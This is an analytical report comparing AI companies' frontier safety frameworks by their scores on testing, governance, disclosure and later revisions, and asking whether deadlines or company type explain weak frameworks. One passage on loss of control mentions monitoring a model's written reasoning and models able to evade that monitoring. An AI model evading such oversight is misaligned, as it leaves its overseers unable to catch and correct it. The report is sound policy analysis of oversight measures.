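Testing models and checking safeguards over time together account for about ten points, which is most of the gap. The early companies' plans covered more of what a company does after choosing its safeguards. For instance, Anthropic would set a regular process for reviewing a deployed system and share material that lets others repeat its tests. Amazon and xAI score 0% for monitoring whether their safeguards keep working, and Microsoft 4%. The deadline companies lead only in watching for new risks, largely because Meta holds workshops with experts to look for dangers that its framework doesn't yet cover.

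The largest single contribution, 2.6 points, comes from whether a company's tests are thorough enough to show what an attacker could get out of a model. A quick test can miss abilities that appear after fine-tuning or when the model has better tools. OpenAI scores 90% here, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and G42 50%. The average for the deadline frameworks is low mainly because xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere score 0%.

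Loss of control contributes another 2.6 points, but even the early companies offered few safeguards against it. Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and for models able to evade that monitoring it cited only research in progress. Several deadline companies did not cover loss of control, so they had no reason to describe safeguards against it. xAI covered it but wrote in its draft that its plans were "not yet fully developed".

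### How often companies promised to test

A promise about testing frequency is easy to check, which makes it a good measure of substance. It also produces an unexpected ranking:

| Company | Group | When it would test again | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | After a four-fold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | 100% |
| Naver | Interim | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises six-fold | 90% |
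| Microsoft | Deadline | At least every six months | 75% |
| G42 | Deadline | Throughout a model's life, with internal reports at least every six months | 50% |
| Magic | Interim | When a model passes a set score on coding tests | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Early | When a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | 10% |
| OpenAI | Early | Before deploying a new frontier model or making certain major changes | 0% |
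| Amazon | Deadline | During training, before deployment and before major updates | 0% |

Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere also score 0%. The two interim companies average 70%, the early companies 37% and the deadline companies 18%. Anthropic accounts for nearly all of the early average, so this criterion adds only about one point to the gap in risk treatment.

The two figures in Naver's schedule match those in Google DeepMind's first framework. Stelling and colleagues scored a later version of Google DeepMind's framework, which no longer had a fixed schedule, so Naver gets credit for a schedule very like the one Google DeepMind gave up. However, Naver describes its schedule as a "goal".

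The scores of 0% for OpenAI and Amazon are somewhat harsh, because an outsider can check whether a company tested a model before release even if the company has no fixed testing schedule. A fixed interval still helps with models already in use, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from them. Microsoft gives this as its reason for the six-month rule.

The same problem with versions affects the larger gap in risk treatment. OpenAI's 38% is for its 2025 revision. Its 2023 framework had only a short list of security steps it might take and one sentence on possible misuse safeguards, less than Microsoft offered on either subject in February 2025. The later version was weaker for two other companies. xAI's draft had promised outside testing of its safeguards, and Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had committed to updating its safety cases after release. Scoring the texts as they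 stood in February 2025 would probably lower OpenAI's score and raise Google DeepMind's and xAI's. The early group might still lead, but its lead would depend more on Anthropic.

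## Who decides, who checks and what is published

Most companies judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. A promise to stop is therefore worth more if the framework makes clear who in the company decides, who can overrule them and how outsiders would find out. At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping their promises. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that safety frameworks need to include risk governance.

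Other high-risk industries try to separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure doesn't determine the decision. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted established principles of risk management to AI companies. Stelling and colleagues based their governance criteria on that work. They looked for people with clear responsibility for risks, advisers who can challenge them, auditors, oversight by the board of directors, a culture in which staff can speak up, and openness with the public.

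### Who can release a model and who can stop it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer's main job is to make sure that the company designs and carries out its policy well. The two share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. Anthropic tells the trust about a release beforehand and consults it about changes to the policy, but neither gives it a veto over the release. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them, which matters because someone who approves a release is badly placed to review it afterwards.

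Anthropic's protections for staff are more detailed. Employees can report a breach of the policy to the officer anonymously, and a report about the officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm will review whether the company followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as quoted by METR, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote every required report without checking whether the reports were right.

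OpenAI published its first framework a month after an upheaval in the company's leadership. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group would review test results and make recommendations, executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) treated the board's power as the main news in the plan. The advisory group would also send its reports to the executives and the board at the same time, according to a company post quoted in *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023). This matters because directors can't overrule a decision if the executives withhold the worst test results from them.

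OpenAI's advisers are less independent than its board. The chief executive appoints them for one-year terms, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, so they depend on the person whose decisions they may need to question. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board to oversee major releases. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same basic structure, in which the committee oversees executives, who can accept or reject the advisers' advice or decide without their taking part.

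OpenAI's 2023 text was stronger on audits than the revision. In it, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods. That goes further than Anthropic's review of procedures, although OpenAI let the advisory group decide how often to hold the audits. In the revised version, outsiders check security and may test safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found no promise to audit the risk assessments or the company's adherence to the framework.

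Google DeepMind's version 2.0, in force at the time of the Paris summit, contains much less. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the plan for a model that had reached the thresholds. The framework lists three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so it is unclear which of them would decide. One council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. Google DeepMind didn't name a responsible executive, describe a role for the board or promise an outside audit. It later removed the councils' names.

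G42's arrangements look more like Anthropic's. A Frontier AI Governance Board reviews risk assessments, checks that G42's most capable models comply with the framework and investigates possible breaches. G42 named the board's four members in a press release: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. It is a committee of managers, not the company's board of directors, and it refers serious breaches to a committee of senior executives. The internal process is therefore clear, but nobody outside management can reverse a release.

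G42 also promises internal audits and an annual external audit of its compliance with the framework. Stelling and colleagues give the external audit 90%, the highest mark among the twelve companies on this criterion, ahead of Anthropic (75%) and OpenAI (50%). G42 announced the annual audits in February 2025, so it should have completed the first by about February 2026. The external audit has nearly the same limit as Anthropic's, because it checks compliance and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. In its press release, G42 used the weaker term "reviews" instead of "audits".

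Some of these arrangements were still plans when G42 published them. G42 planned a three-phase rollout and set aside the first six months to create governance structures and basic security. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that the company had already appointed the governance board.

### The other companies

The remaining deadline companies and Naver mostly say who has authority over a model. Fewer of them describe anyone who could challenge that person.

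| Company | Who has authority | Who checks or challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and board oversight, under existing company procedures |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | No audit; test results go to three senior functions |
| NVIDIA | Risk management teams that can "intervene" | Interviews with engineers and regular safety drills; no audit |
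| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | A working group chooses which issues reach the board |
| Meta | An unnamed "leadership team" | Reviewers from several disciplines, "as needed" |
| xAI (revised) | Not clearly stated | The company's own regular reviews; outside experts at its discretion |
| Cohere | The Chief Scientist, by delegation from the chief executive | Outside security testing |

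For each release, Microsoft's executives must receive a written case that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards will allow a secure deployment. Microsoft is also the clearest of the twelve companies about internal audit, but it scores only 50% because the auditors might check procedures without examining the risks themselves. Seven companies, including OpenAI, score 0%.

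Amazon's arrangement is obviously weak because the company describes no one outside management who could object to a release. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports it to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of model development, who has the strongest reason of the three to want the model released. Senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment.

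Naver is unusual because its board makes the decisions, whereas OpenAI's board can only reverse executives' decisions. Stelling and colleagues give both companies 90% for board oversight. Naver's arrangement depends on the working group bringing issues to the board. Magic, the other interim company, promised to report to its board every three months on its benchmark scores and progress with its framework. None of the other governance passages that METR quotes sets an interval for reporting to directors.

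### What the companies would publish

The deadline companies compare better on disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each score 75% for promising to tell the public about risks and test results. Amazon, Meta, G42 and Cohere score 50%, and Google DeepMind 25%. Microsoft, for example, promises to publish a model's capabilities, limitations, relevant test results and risk grade, except for information that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

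Some companies also promise to inform governments. Anthropic will notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections than its Level 2 standard. G42 will give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detail than it publishes, and will share threat intelligence with other companies. Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform the authorities when a model poses a serious public safety risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

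Broken promises about disclosure are also the easiest for outsiders to catch. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies normally publish them. xAI's high mark for disclosure therefore reflects the text of its framework, not its conduct. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, so even a company that keeps its promises can control what the public learns.

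### SaferAI's governance scores

| Group | Governance scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Google DeepMind 12% | 32% |
| Interim | Naver 18%, Magic 10% | 14% |
| Deadline | G42 38%, Microsoft 25%, NVIDIA 23%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15%, Cohere 7% | 21% |

Six of the seven deadline companies score higher than Google DeepMind, and G42 also scores higher than OpenAI. The early companies still lead by about 11 points on average, but Anthropic accounts for most of that lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together average about 24%, three points above the deadline group. Leaving out G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, lowers the deadline group's average to 18%.

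These scores, too, describe the frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Google DeepMind would probably have scored a little higher with version 2.0, which at least named its councils. xAI and NVIDIA would probably have scored lower with their earlier texts, since METR first credited them with accountability in its December 2025 edition.

The scores also combine very different things. NVIDIA comes fifth largely because it keeps a register of possible hazards, interviews engineers about early signs of risk and runs emergency drills. These daily practices are useful, but an outsider can't tell from them who would stop a release. No company scores as much as 50% on governance overall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers companies' wider safety work, similarly found that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight.

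### Existing governance or cheap promises

Some companies writing their first framework did better on governance than Google DeepMind, possibly because large companies could describe what they already had and didn't need to invent much for the deadline. Microsoft's framework supports this explanation, since it refers to "existing concern reporting channels" and "broader corporate governance procedures". Amazon likewise placed its framework within a company-wide programme for responsible AI.

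However, the larger companies don't score higher. Six of the twelve frameworks come from large listed companies or their subsidiaries: Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Naver, Meta and Google DeepMind. They average 19%, while the other six average 26%. Google DeepMind and Meta both score below the median of 20%, despite the extensive corporate governance of the companies they belong to. Existing governance helps to explain Microsoft's framework, but it could just as easily lead a company to write less because it assumes its other policies cover the subject. METR notes that some companies may have separate policies for parts of accountability.

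Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside what they call the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This may mean that the leading developers could learn from the others. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies far from the frontier may promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

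G42 fits the second interpretation in one respect. Under its framework, G42 presumes that a model is below a threshold if it performs worse on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be safely below that threshold. A company that trails the leaders could rely on this rule for years, and its governance board might never have to deal with a dangerous model. But G42 still has to pay for the annual audit and the internal reports every six months, whatever its models can do.

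Being far from the frontier may have made G42's promises easier to write, but it didn't lead other companies to write similar ones. The five frontier companies average 25% on governance, while the other seven, which might never have to carry out their promises, average 20%. Cohere and Magic had at least as much freedom as G42 to make ambitious promises, yet they have the two lowest scores.

### Borrowing from others

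G42 had a more direct way to get a good score. It credits SaferAI and METR with collaborating on its framework, and some of its wording closely resembles Anthropic's. Anthropic makes an officer responsible for "ensuring this policy is designed and implemented effectively", and G42 makes its governance board responsible for "ensuring this Framework is designed appropriately and implemented effectively". Both also promise to consult outside experts on "capability and safeguards assessments". G42 is as committed by a copied promise as by an original one, but a copied promise is weaker evidence that the company worked out for itself how to control a dangerous model.

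Governance is the easiest part of a framework to copy, because a company can promise an annual audit without solving any research problem. If a company adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had for each criterion, it would score 75% on governance, compared with 54% on risk treatment, 47% on risk identification and 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores highest because board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have a long history in banking, aviation and nuclear power. Nobody has a comparably mature method for estimating how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

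Yet the median governance score is 20%, which leaves a gap of 55 points, the widest in any of the four dimensions. Borrowing explains why good provisions exist, but most companies didn't borrow them. The Seoul deadline gave companies a reason to write a governance section, and they had several published examples to work from. The typical section still described who would approve a release, with little about who could prevent one.

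Industry guidance was not much more demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in November 2024, says companies "may list firm commitments" on internal compliance where this is feasible and other governance documents don't already cover it. It says they should also specify internal and external oversight, but only "as appropriate". Google DeepMind could follow this advice and still publish almost nothing about who decides. Its other policies may well be stronger, but unless they are public, outsiders can't use them to check whether it has kept its promises.

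## Whether the deadline or the kind of company explains the difference

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34% overall, OpenAI's 33% and Google DeepMind's 20%. These three early frameworks average 29%, against 17% for the seven deadline frameworks. But that comparison leaves out the two interim companies, Magic (11%) and Naver (10%), which also published before 2025. If they count as early, the early average falls to 22%, and the median is 20% for the early frameworks and 18% for the deadline ones.

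The size of the gap depends heavily on where the line falls and which companies are included:

| Comparison | Earlier companies | Later companies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early against deadline | 29% (3) | 17% (7) | 12 |
| Early and interim against deadline | 22% (5) | 17% (7) | 4 |
| Early against interim and deadline | 29% (3) | 16% (9) | 13 |
| Early against deadline, without G42 | 29% (3) | 16% (6) | 13 |
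| Early against deadline, without Anthropic and OpenAI | 20% (1) | 17% (7) | 3 |

None of these ways of grouping the companies is obviously right. Naver had promised governments a framework by signing the Seoul commitments, but it published in 2024, before the deadline. It therefore belongs with the deadline companies when testing whether such promises produce thin documents, but with the early ones when testing whether last-minute writing does.

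The gap also depends largely on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 220 possible groups of three among the twelve companies, only three average 29% or more, and all three include both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lead this large would therefore be unusual if scores were unrelated to publication dates. The smaller lead of the five companies that published before 2025 is unremarkable, since about one in five random groups of that size would score at least as high.

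The companies fall into three clusters by score. Anthropic and OpenAI score at least nine points higher than every other company. Google DeepMind and every deadline company except Cohere score between 16% and 24%. Magic, Naver and Cohere score lowest, at 8% to 11%. Magic and Naver both published before 2025, so publishing early did not guarantee a substantial framework.

SaferAI scored the frameworks in force in late 2025, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how the deadline affected first versions. Explaining the gap requires knowing what else the companies did and when.

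### Four possible explanations

The deadline could have lowered the average score by leading companies to write thinner frameworks than they would have written with more time. It could also have prompted reluctant companies to write frameworks when they would otherwise have written nothing, in which case the average would fall without any framework getting worse. For example, adding the seven deadline companies to the early three lowers the average from 29% to 21%, even though the early frameworks are unchanged.

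Two other explanations have less to do with the date. Companies with less capable models may need less elaborate plans, and later authors could copy what earlier ones had written. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | How a framework would become thin | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | The authors run out of time | Companies that published well before the deadline do better, and texts improve after it |
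| Reluctance | The company has little interest or expertise in severe risks | The same companies lag on other safety promises with other dates |
| Distance from the frontier | The company sees less need for precautions | Meta and xAI, which build leading models, do about as well as the early companies |
| Copying | The authors borrow headings without working out the content | Later frameworks are good where borrowing is easy and poor elsewhere |

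The distinction matters for anyone setting the next deadline, because a rushed company needs more time, but a reluctant one might write the same document even with extra months.

There is little evidence that companies rushed. The original signatories had almost nine months to write their frameworks. Naver and Magic, which published before the deadline, scored lower than six of the seven deadline companies. xAI took another six months to replace its draft, and Stelling and colleagues found "may" throughout the new version in places where the draft had used "would". The extra time did bring some improvement, since METR credited xAI with accountability only after the revision. NVIDIA is the company most likely to have rushed, because it signed later than the original sixteen and left out most of the expected components, but Cohere left out just as many despite having almost nine months.

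Distance from the frontier is harder to test, because the early companies were all leading developers. The table divides the companies by date and by whether they belong to Stelling and colleagues' "frontier five":

| | Early | Interim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier five | 29.0% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | None | 18.5% (Meta, xAI) |
| Other companies | None | 10.5% (Magic, Naver) | 16.8% (G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere) |

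Among the deadline companies, the two at the frontier, Meta and xAI, score less than two points higher than the other five. If distance from the frontier were the main cause of thin frameworks, their scores should be much closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Distance may still matter for the smallest developers, since Magic, Naver and Cohere have the three lowest scores. A more serious problem is that no company outside the frontier five published before the Seoul summit, so nobody can compare an early framework from a less capable developer with a later one.

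Copying should, if anything, have helped the later companies, because several of the best provisions were already public by early 2025. METR now offers two sample frameworks, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, though it calls them illustrative and does not recommend them. It is also available to advise companies. G42 borrowed the most openly and has the best score in the deadline group, so copying explains its good result better than any company's poor one.

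### What research on late adopters predicts

Organisation researchers have long suspected that late adopters of a practice care more about appearances. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the reform, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt early, but were little help in predicting later adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then cities were adopting the reform because people had come to expect it. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) found a similar pattern in *Customization or Conformity?*, which studied how American hospitals adopted total quality management, a method for continually improving how an organisation works. Early adopters tended to adapt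 the method to their needs, while later ones tended to adopt the standard version. If AI companies behave the same way, later frameworks should have all the usual parts but little thought behind them.

A later study of quality management in American hospitals, Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss's *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009), found that early adopters wanted to look legitimate as well as to perform better. The same could be true of Anthropic in 2023, since being first with a safety policy is good for a company's reputation. The theory also fits the AI frameworks poorly. If it held, the interim companies would score between the other two groups, but they score below both. Cohere adapted its framework to its own business more than almost any other company and has the lowest score, while G42 followed existing models closely and did well. SaferAI's method probably contributes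 to this, because it gives companies credit for including the elements that risk managers expect. Most of the deadline frameworks also came only seventeen months after Anthropic's, so being late means much less here than it did for American cities.

### Google DeepMind at two summits

Google DeepMind is the only early company that revised its framework in the weeks before the Paris summit. If the approaching deadline made companies write thinner frameworks, its version 2.0, from 4 February 2025, should be thinner than the May 2024 version.

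Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was more precise in some respects. One AI research threshold had previously given the example of tripling the pace of progress. Version 2.0 instead gave the example of doubling it compared with "2020–2024 rates", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. That is a lower threshold with a stated baseline, although an outsider would still struggle to measure it. Version 2.0 also had two separate cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks. Google DeepMind named the evidence it would use to monitor a model after release, including incidents of misuse, further tests of safeguards and updated threat models.

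Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was probably less precise about the timing of tests, since Stein-Perlman's complaint suggests that the fixed schedule of 2024 had already gone. It also contained the clause about other companies' conduct that Johnston criticised. The revision had both gains and losses, and did not clearly make the commitments thinner. Google DeepMind removed much more detail in version 3.0, in September 2025, when no summit was close.

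This is only a weak test of the effect of rushing, though. Google DeepMind was revising an existing text, with staff who had done the work before, and it could have missed the Paris date without breaking its promise to publish. Microsoft and Amazon had neither advantage. Both Google DeepMind versions also appeared within a week of a summit, so comparing them can't show what the company would have written without a summit approaching. The comparison does show that an experienced company could publish just before a deadline without a general loss of substance.

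### The UK's request in 2023

The early companies were in contact with governments before they published their safety frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met British prime minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023. They discussed the risk of human extinction and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the following month, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November.

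In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading companies to set out their safety policies, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The companies published their answers on 27 October, a few days before the summit. The request covered nine areas, listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), including testing, security, misuse, reporting on models and "responsible capability scaling". The last of these was close to a safety framework, in which a company would say in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work.

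Anthropic published its framework on 19 September, the same month as the request, and had probably begun writing it earlier. OpenAI's came about seven weeks after the companies answered the request, and Google DeepMind's less than seven months after. At least two of the three early frameworks therefore came after a government had asked for something similar, which weakens any simple contrast between voluntary frameworks and those written under government pressure.

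The Seoul commitments were also inspired by the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. These three companies had helped to bring about the summits as well. Microsoft and Cohere were writing to a specification based on their competitors' documents, so it is not surprising that the early frameworks fit it better.

The request is more useful as a test of reluctance, because it asked seven companies about capability scaling, with answers due on the same date. The seven were the three early companies and Amazon, Inflection AI, Meta and Microsoft. (The UK government's press release counted six, leaving out Inflection, but its list of the answers includes all seven.) The three early companies had each published a framework by about eight months after the request. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took more than fifteen months from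 the date of their answers and published only when a specific promise fell due, while Inflection never published a framework.

The date was the same for all seven companies, so it can't explain why they responded so differently. The reason must be something about the companies. An obvious possibility is that some were less willing, but there are two others. The UK government wrote that capability scaling was meant for frontier AI and "not designed for lower capability" systems, so Amazon could reasonably have thought it less urgent. That excuse is less convincing for Meta. The government had also asked only for an account of each company's policies, which a company could give without promising to write a framework, so Amazon, Meta and Microsoft broke no promise by waiting.

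Reviewers at the time criticized the companies more than the government's request. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, called most of the requests "fine asks" but noted important priorities that company policies would not address at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared answers from six companies, including the early ones, with 42 practices that the UK government had published the same day, and found that leading companies were not meeting them. Stein-Perlman was one of the reviewers, so he had helped make the same complaint about both early and deadline companies before he criticized the deadline frameworks in 2025.

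### The White House commitments

The closest parallel to the Seoul promise is the set of eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the sixteen companies on each. A company earned a point if documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

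| Group | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

(One of the individual scores is probably a misprint, because those given for the September group average 42.9%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

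Earlier signatories clearly scored higher, possibly because they had more time to publish evidence. But the July and September groups signed only two months apart, and both had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the difference between those two groups. They suggest that the July companies' existing business practices matched the commitments better. Apple had only about five months, so lack of time is a more plausible, though unproven, explanation for its score.

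The commitments suited some companies better than others. All eight companies that signed in September scored zero on protecting model weights, but several do little model development and may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to a company's role. The Seoul commitments had the same problem to a lesser degree, since they asked Cohere and OpenAI for the same kind of document.

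Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates high scorers from low scorers even better than the signing date does. Its six members have the six highest scores, and all of them signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. If signing early explained the high scores, Inflection should have done better, but one company isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

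Part of the members' lead is also automatic, because one indicator gives a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and companies earned that point mainly through Forum membership. The Forum also publishes guidance meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Membership may therefore raise a company's score as well as indicate what kind of company it is.

Eight companies have both a White House score and a safety framework, which makes it possible to compare how each did on two different promises:

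| Company | Framework group | White House score | SaferAI overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | Early | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Early | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Deadline | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | Deadline | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | Deadline | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | Deadline | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | Deadline | 43% | 8% |

Companies rank very similarly on the White House commitments and on their frameworks. The early companies average 80% on the commitments and the five deadline companies average 60%. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence six weeks before the Paris summit, so those five companies were already behind before they published their frameworks, and writing to the deadline can't have caused that. Google and Microsoft are an especially informative comparison because Google's framework was early and Microsoft's was written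 for the deadline. Microsoft is about three points behind Google on the White House commitments and two points behind on its framework. If the deadline had made Microsoft's framework much thinner, the second gap should be larger.

This is the best available evidence that the kind of company matters more than the deadline, but the two scores are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks among the documents they searched. Anthropic, for instance, earned a point for an insider-threat programme described in its security standard. The early companies could therefore gain points for having published a framework, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had none. The White House scores also reflect a company's disclosed actions, whereas SaferAI's reflect the promises in a single document. G42, xAI, Magic and Naver never signed the White House commitments, so a third of the companies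 with frameworks are missing from the comparison.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

Of the four explanations, reluctance has the most support and rushing has the least. But the evidence for reluctance is mostly that the same companies tend to do well or badly on different occasions. Differences in interest in severe risks could produce that pattern, but so could differences in expertise, money, model capability, or membership of a body where companies discuss the same problems. Anthropic and OpenAI had most of these advantages together, so a comparison of twelve companies cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

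A company's standing on safety can also change. In July 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index of companies' wider safety work, with a C+ and two Cs. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, though both had met the same deadline with their first frameworks. Mistral AI, which had signed at Seoul but had not published a framework, came last. The order at the top and bottom fits the idea that some companies care more about safety than others, but the movement in between means that the kind of company is not a fixed trait that was settled by 2023.

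Separating the effect of the deadline from the effect of the kind of company would require cases that don't exist, such as a company as committed as Anthropic that wrote its first framework only because of the Paris deadline, or a reluctant company that wrote one in 2023 without having promised to. Internal drafts, or interviews with the people who wrote the deadline frameworks, could show whether companies cut commitments because time was short or because executives or lawyers objected. Scoring all twelve first versions by the same method would at least remove the effect of later revisions.

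If Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not published thin frameworks in February 2025, they would probably have published none, since the UK's request had not led them to write one. They might have written firmer ones if the Seoul text had specified a minimum level of detail or an outside reviewer. All seven companies that wrote for the deadline worked from the same text, so their frameworks can't show how a stricter text would have worked.

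## Later revisions and frameworks written for legal deadlines

If companies wrote thin frameworks in February 2025 because they ran out of time, later versions should have more substance. Several companies have since revised theirs. Governments have also set deadlines backed by penalties, which allows voluntary frameworks to be compared with legally required ones. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement.

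### xAI and Google DeepMind

In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six, as the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. xAI released Grok 4 in July, before the update. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI published no model card for Grok 4, despite having committed to share test results, and that the model's cyber abilities exceeded the example thresholds in the draft. The updated framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August no longer contained those thresholds.

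This order of events looks bad, but the thresholds were only examples, and the LessWrong post describes the draft as not implemented. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change, so outsiders can only guess whether Grok 4's results influenced it. The missing model card is harder to excuse, because publishing test results requires no new research. The August text would not clearly have required one either, since in it xAI promised to share results only with "relevant audiences".

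xAI weakened other promises in August as well. In the draft it would have notified law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, but now it "may notify" them. It had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The new version says only that xAI may show such experts unredacted copies of what it publishes.

The August framework contains some firm details. Besides its limits on dangerous answers and on lying, it lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that Grok must not substantially help with, such as getting round controls on restricted supplies. xAI identified the steps with outside specialists and uses automated filters to block conversations about them. For cyberattacks, xAI relies on training and instructing the model to refuse, because independent tests had found its models less capable than a human professional.

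xAI wrote that its protections were sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, but this claim is weaker than it looks. According to the LessWrong post, Elon Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. This was only an accusation, and it concerned code rather than model weights. Still, a motivated thief can recruit or deceive an employee, so a company can't easily make this claim if it can't control its insiders.

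Google DeepMind, which had published early, made changes of the same kind in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions:

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Names the kinds of help that count, such as "dual-use scientific protocols" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
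| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Speeding up AI research | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Watching a released model | Four named kinds of evidence | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Safety cases | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |

Google DeepMind may have detailed internal reference scenarios, in which case its staff could be working to a more precise threshold than before. But outsiders can't see the scenarios, so they have less to check. The framework has also become broader. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models.

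When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also dropped a workstream for finding new categories of risk. In the 2023 version, OpenAI had admitted that its existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no process for identifying new ones in the revision.

None of these three companies had a summit to prepare for when it made these cuts, so a deadline is a poor explanation for them. Companies with more time didn't reliably write firmer documents, whether they first published in 2023 or 2025.

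### Anthropic's third version

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that most reviewers had considered the best. Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the main changes:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't keep risk acceptable | Pause development and deployment | No such commitment |
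| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
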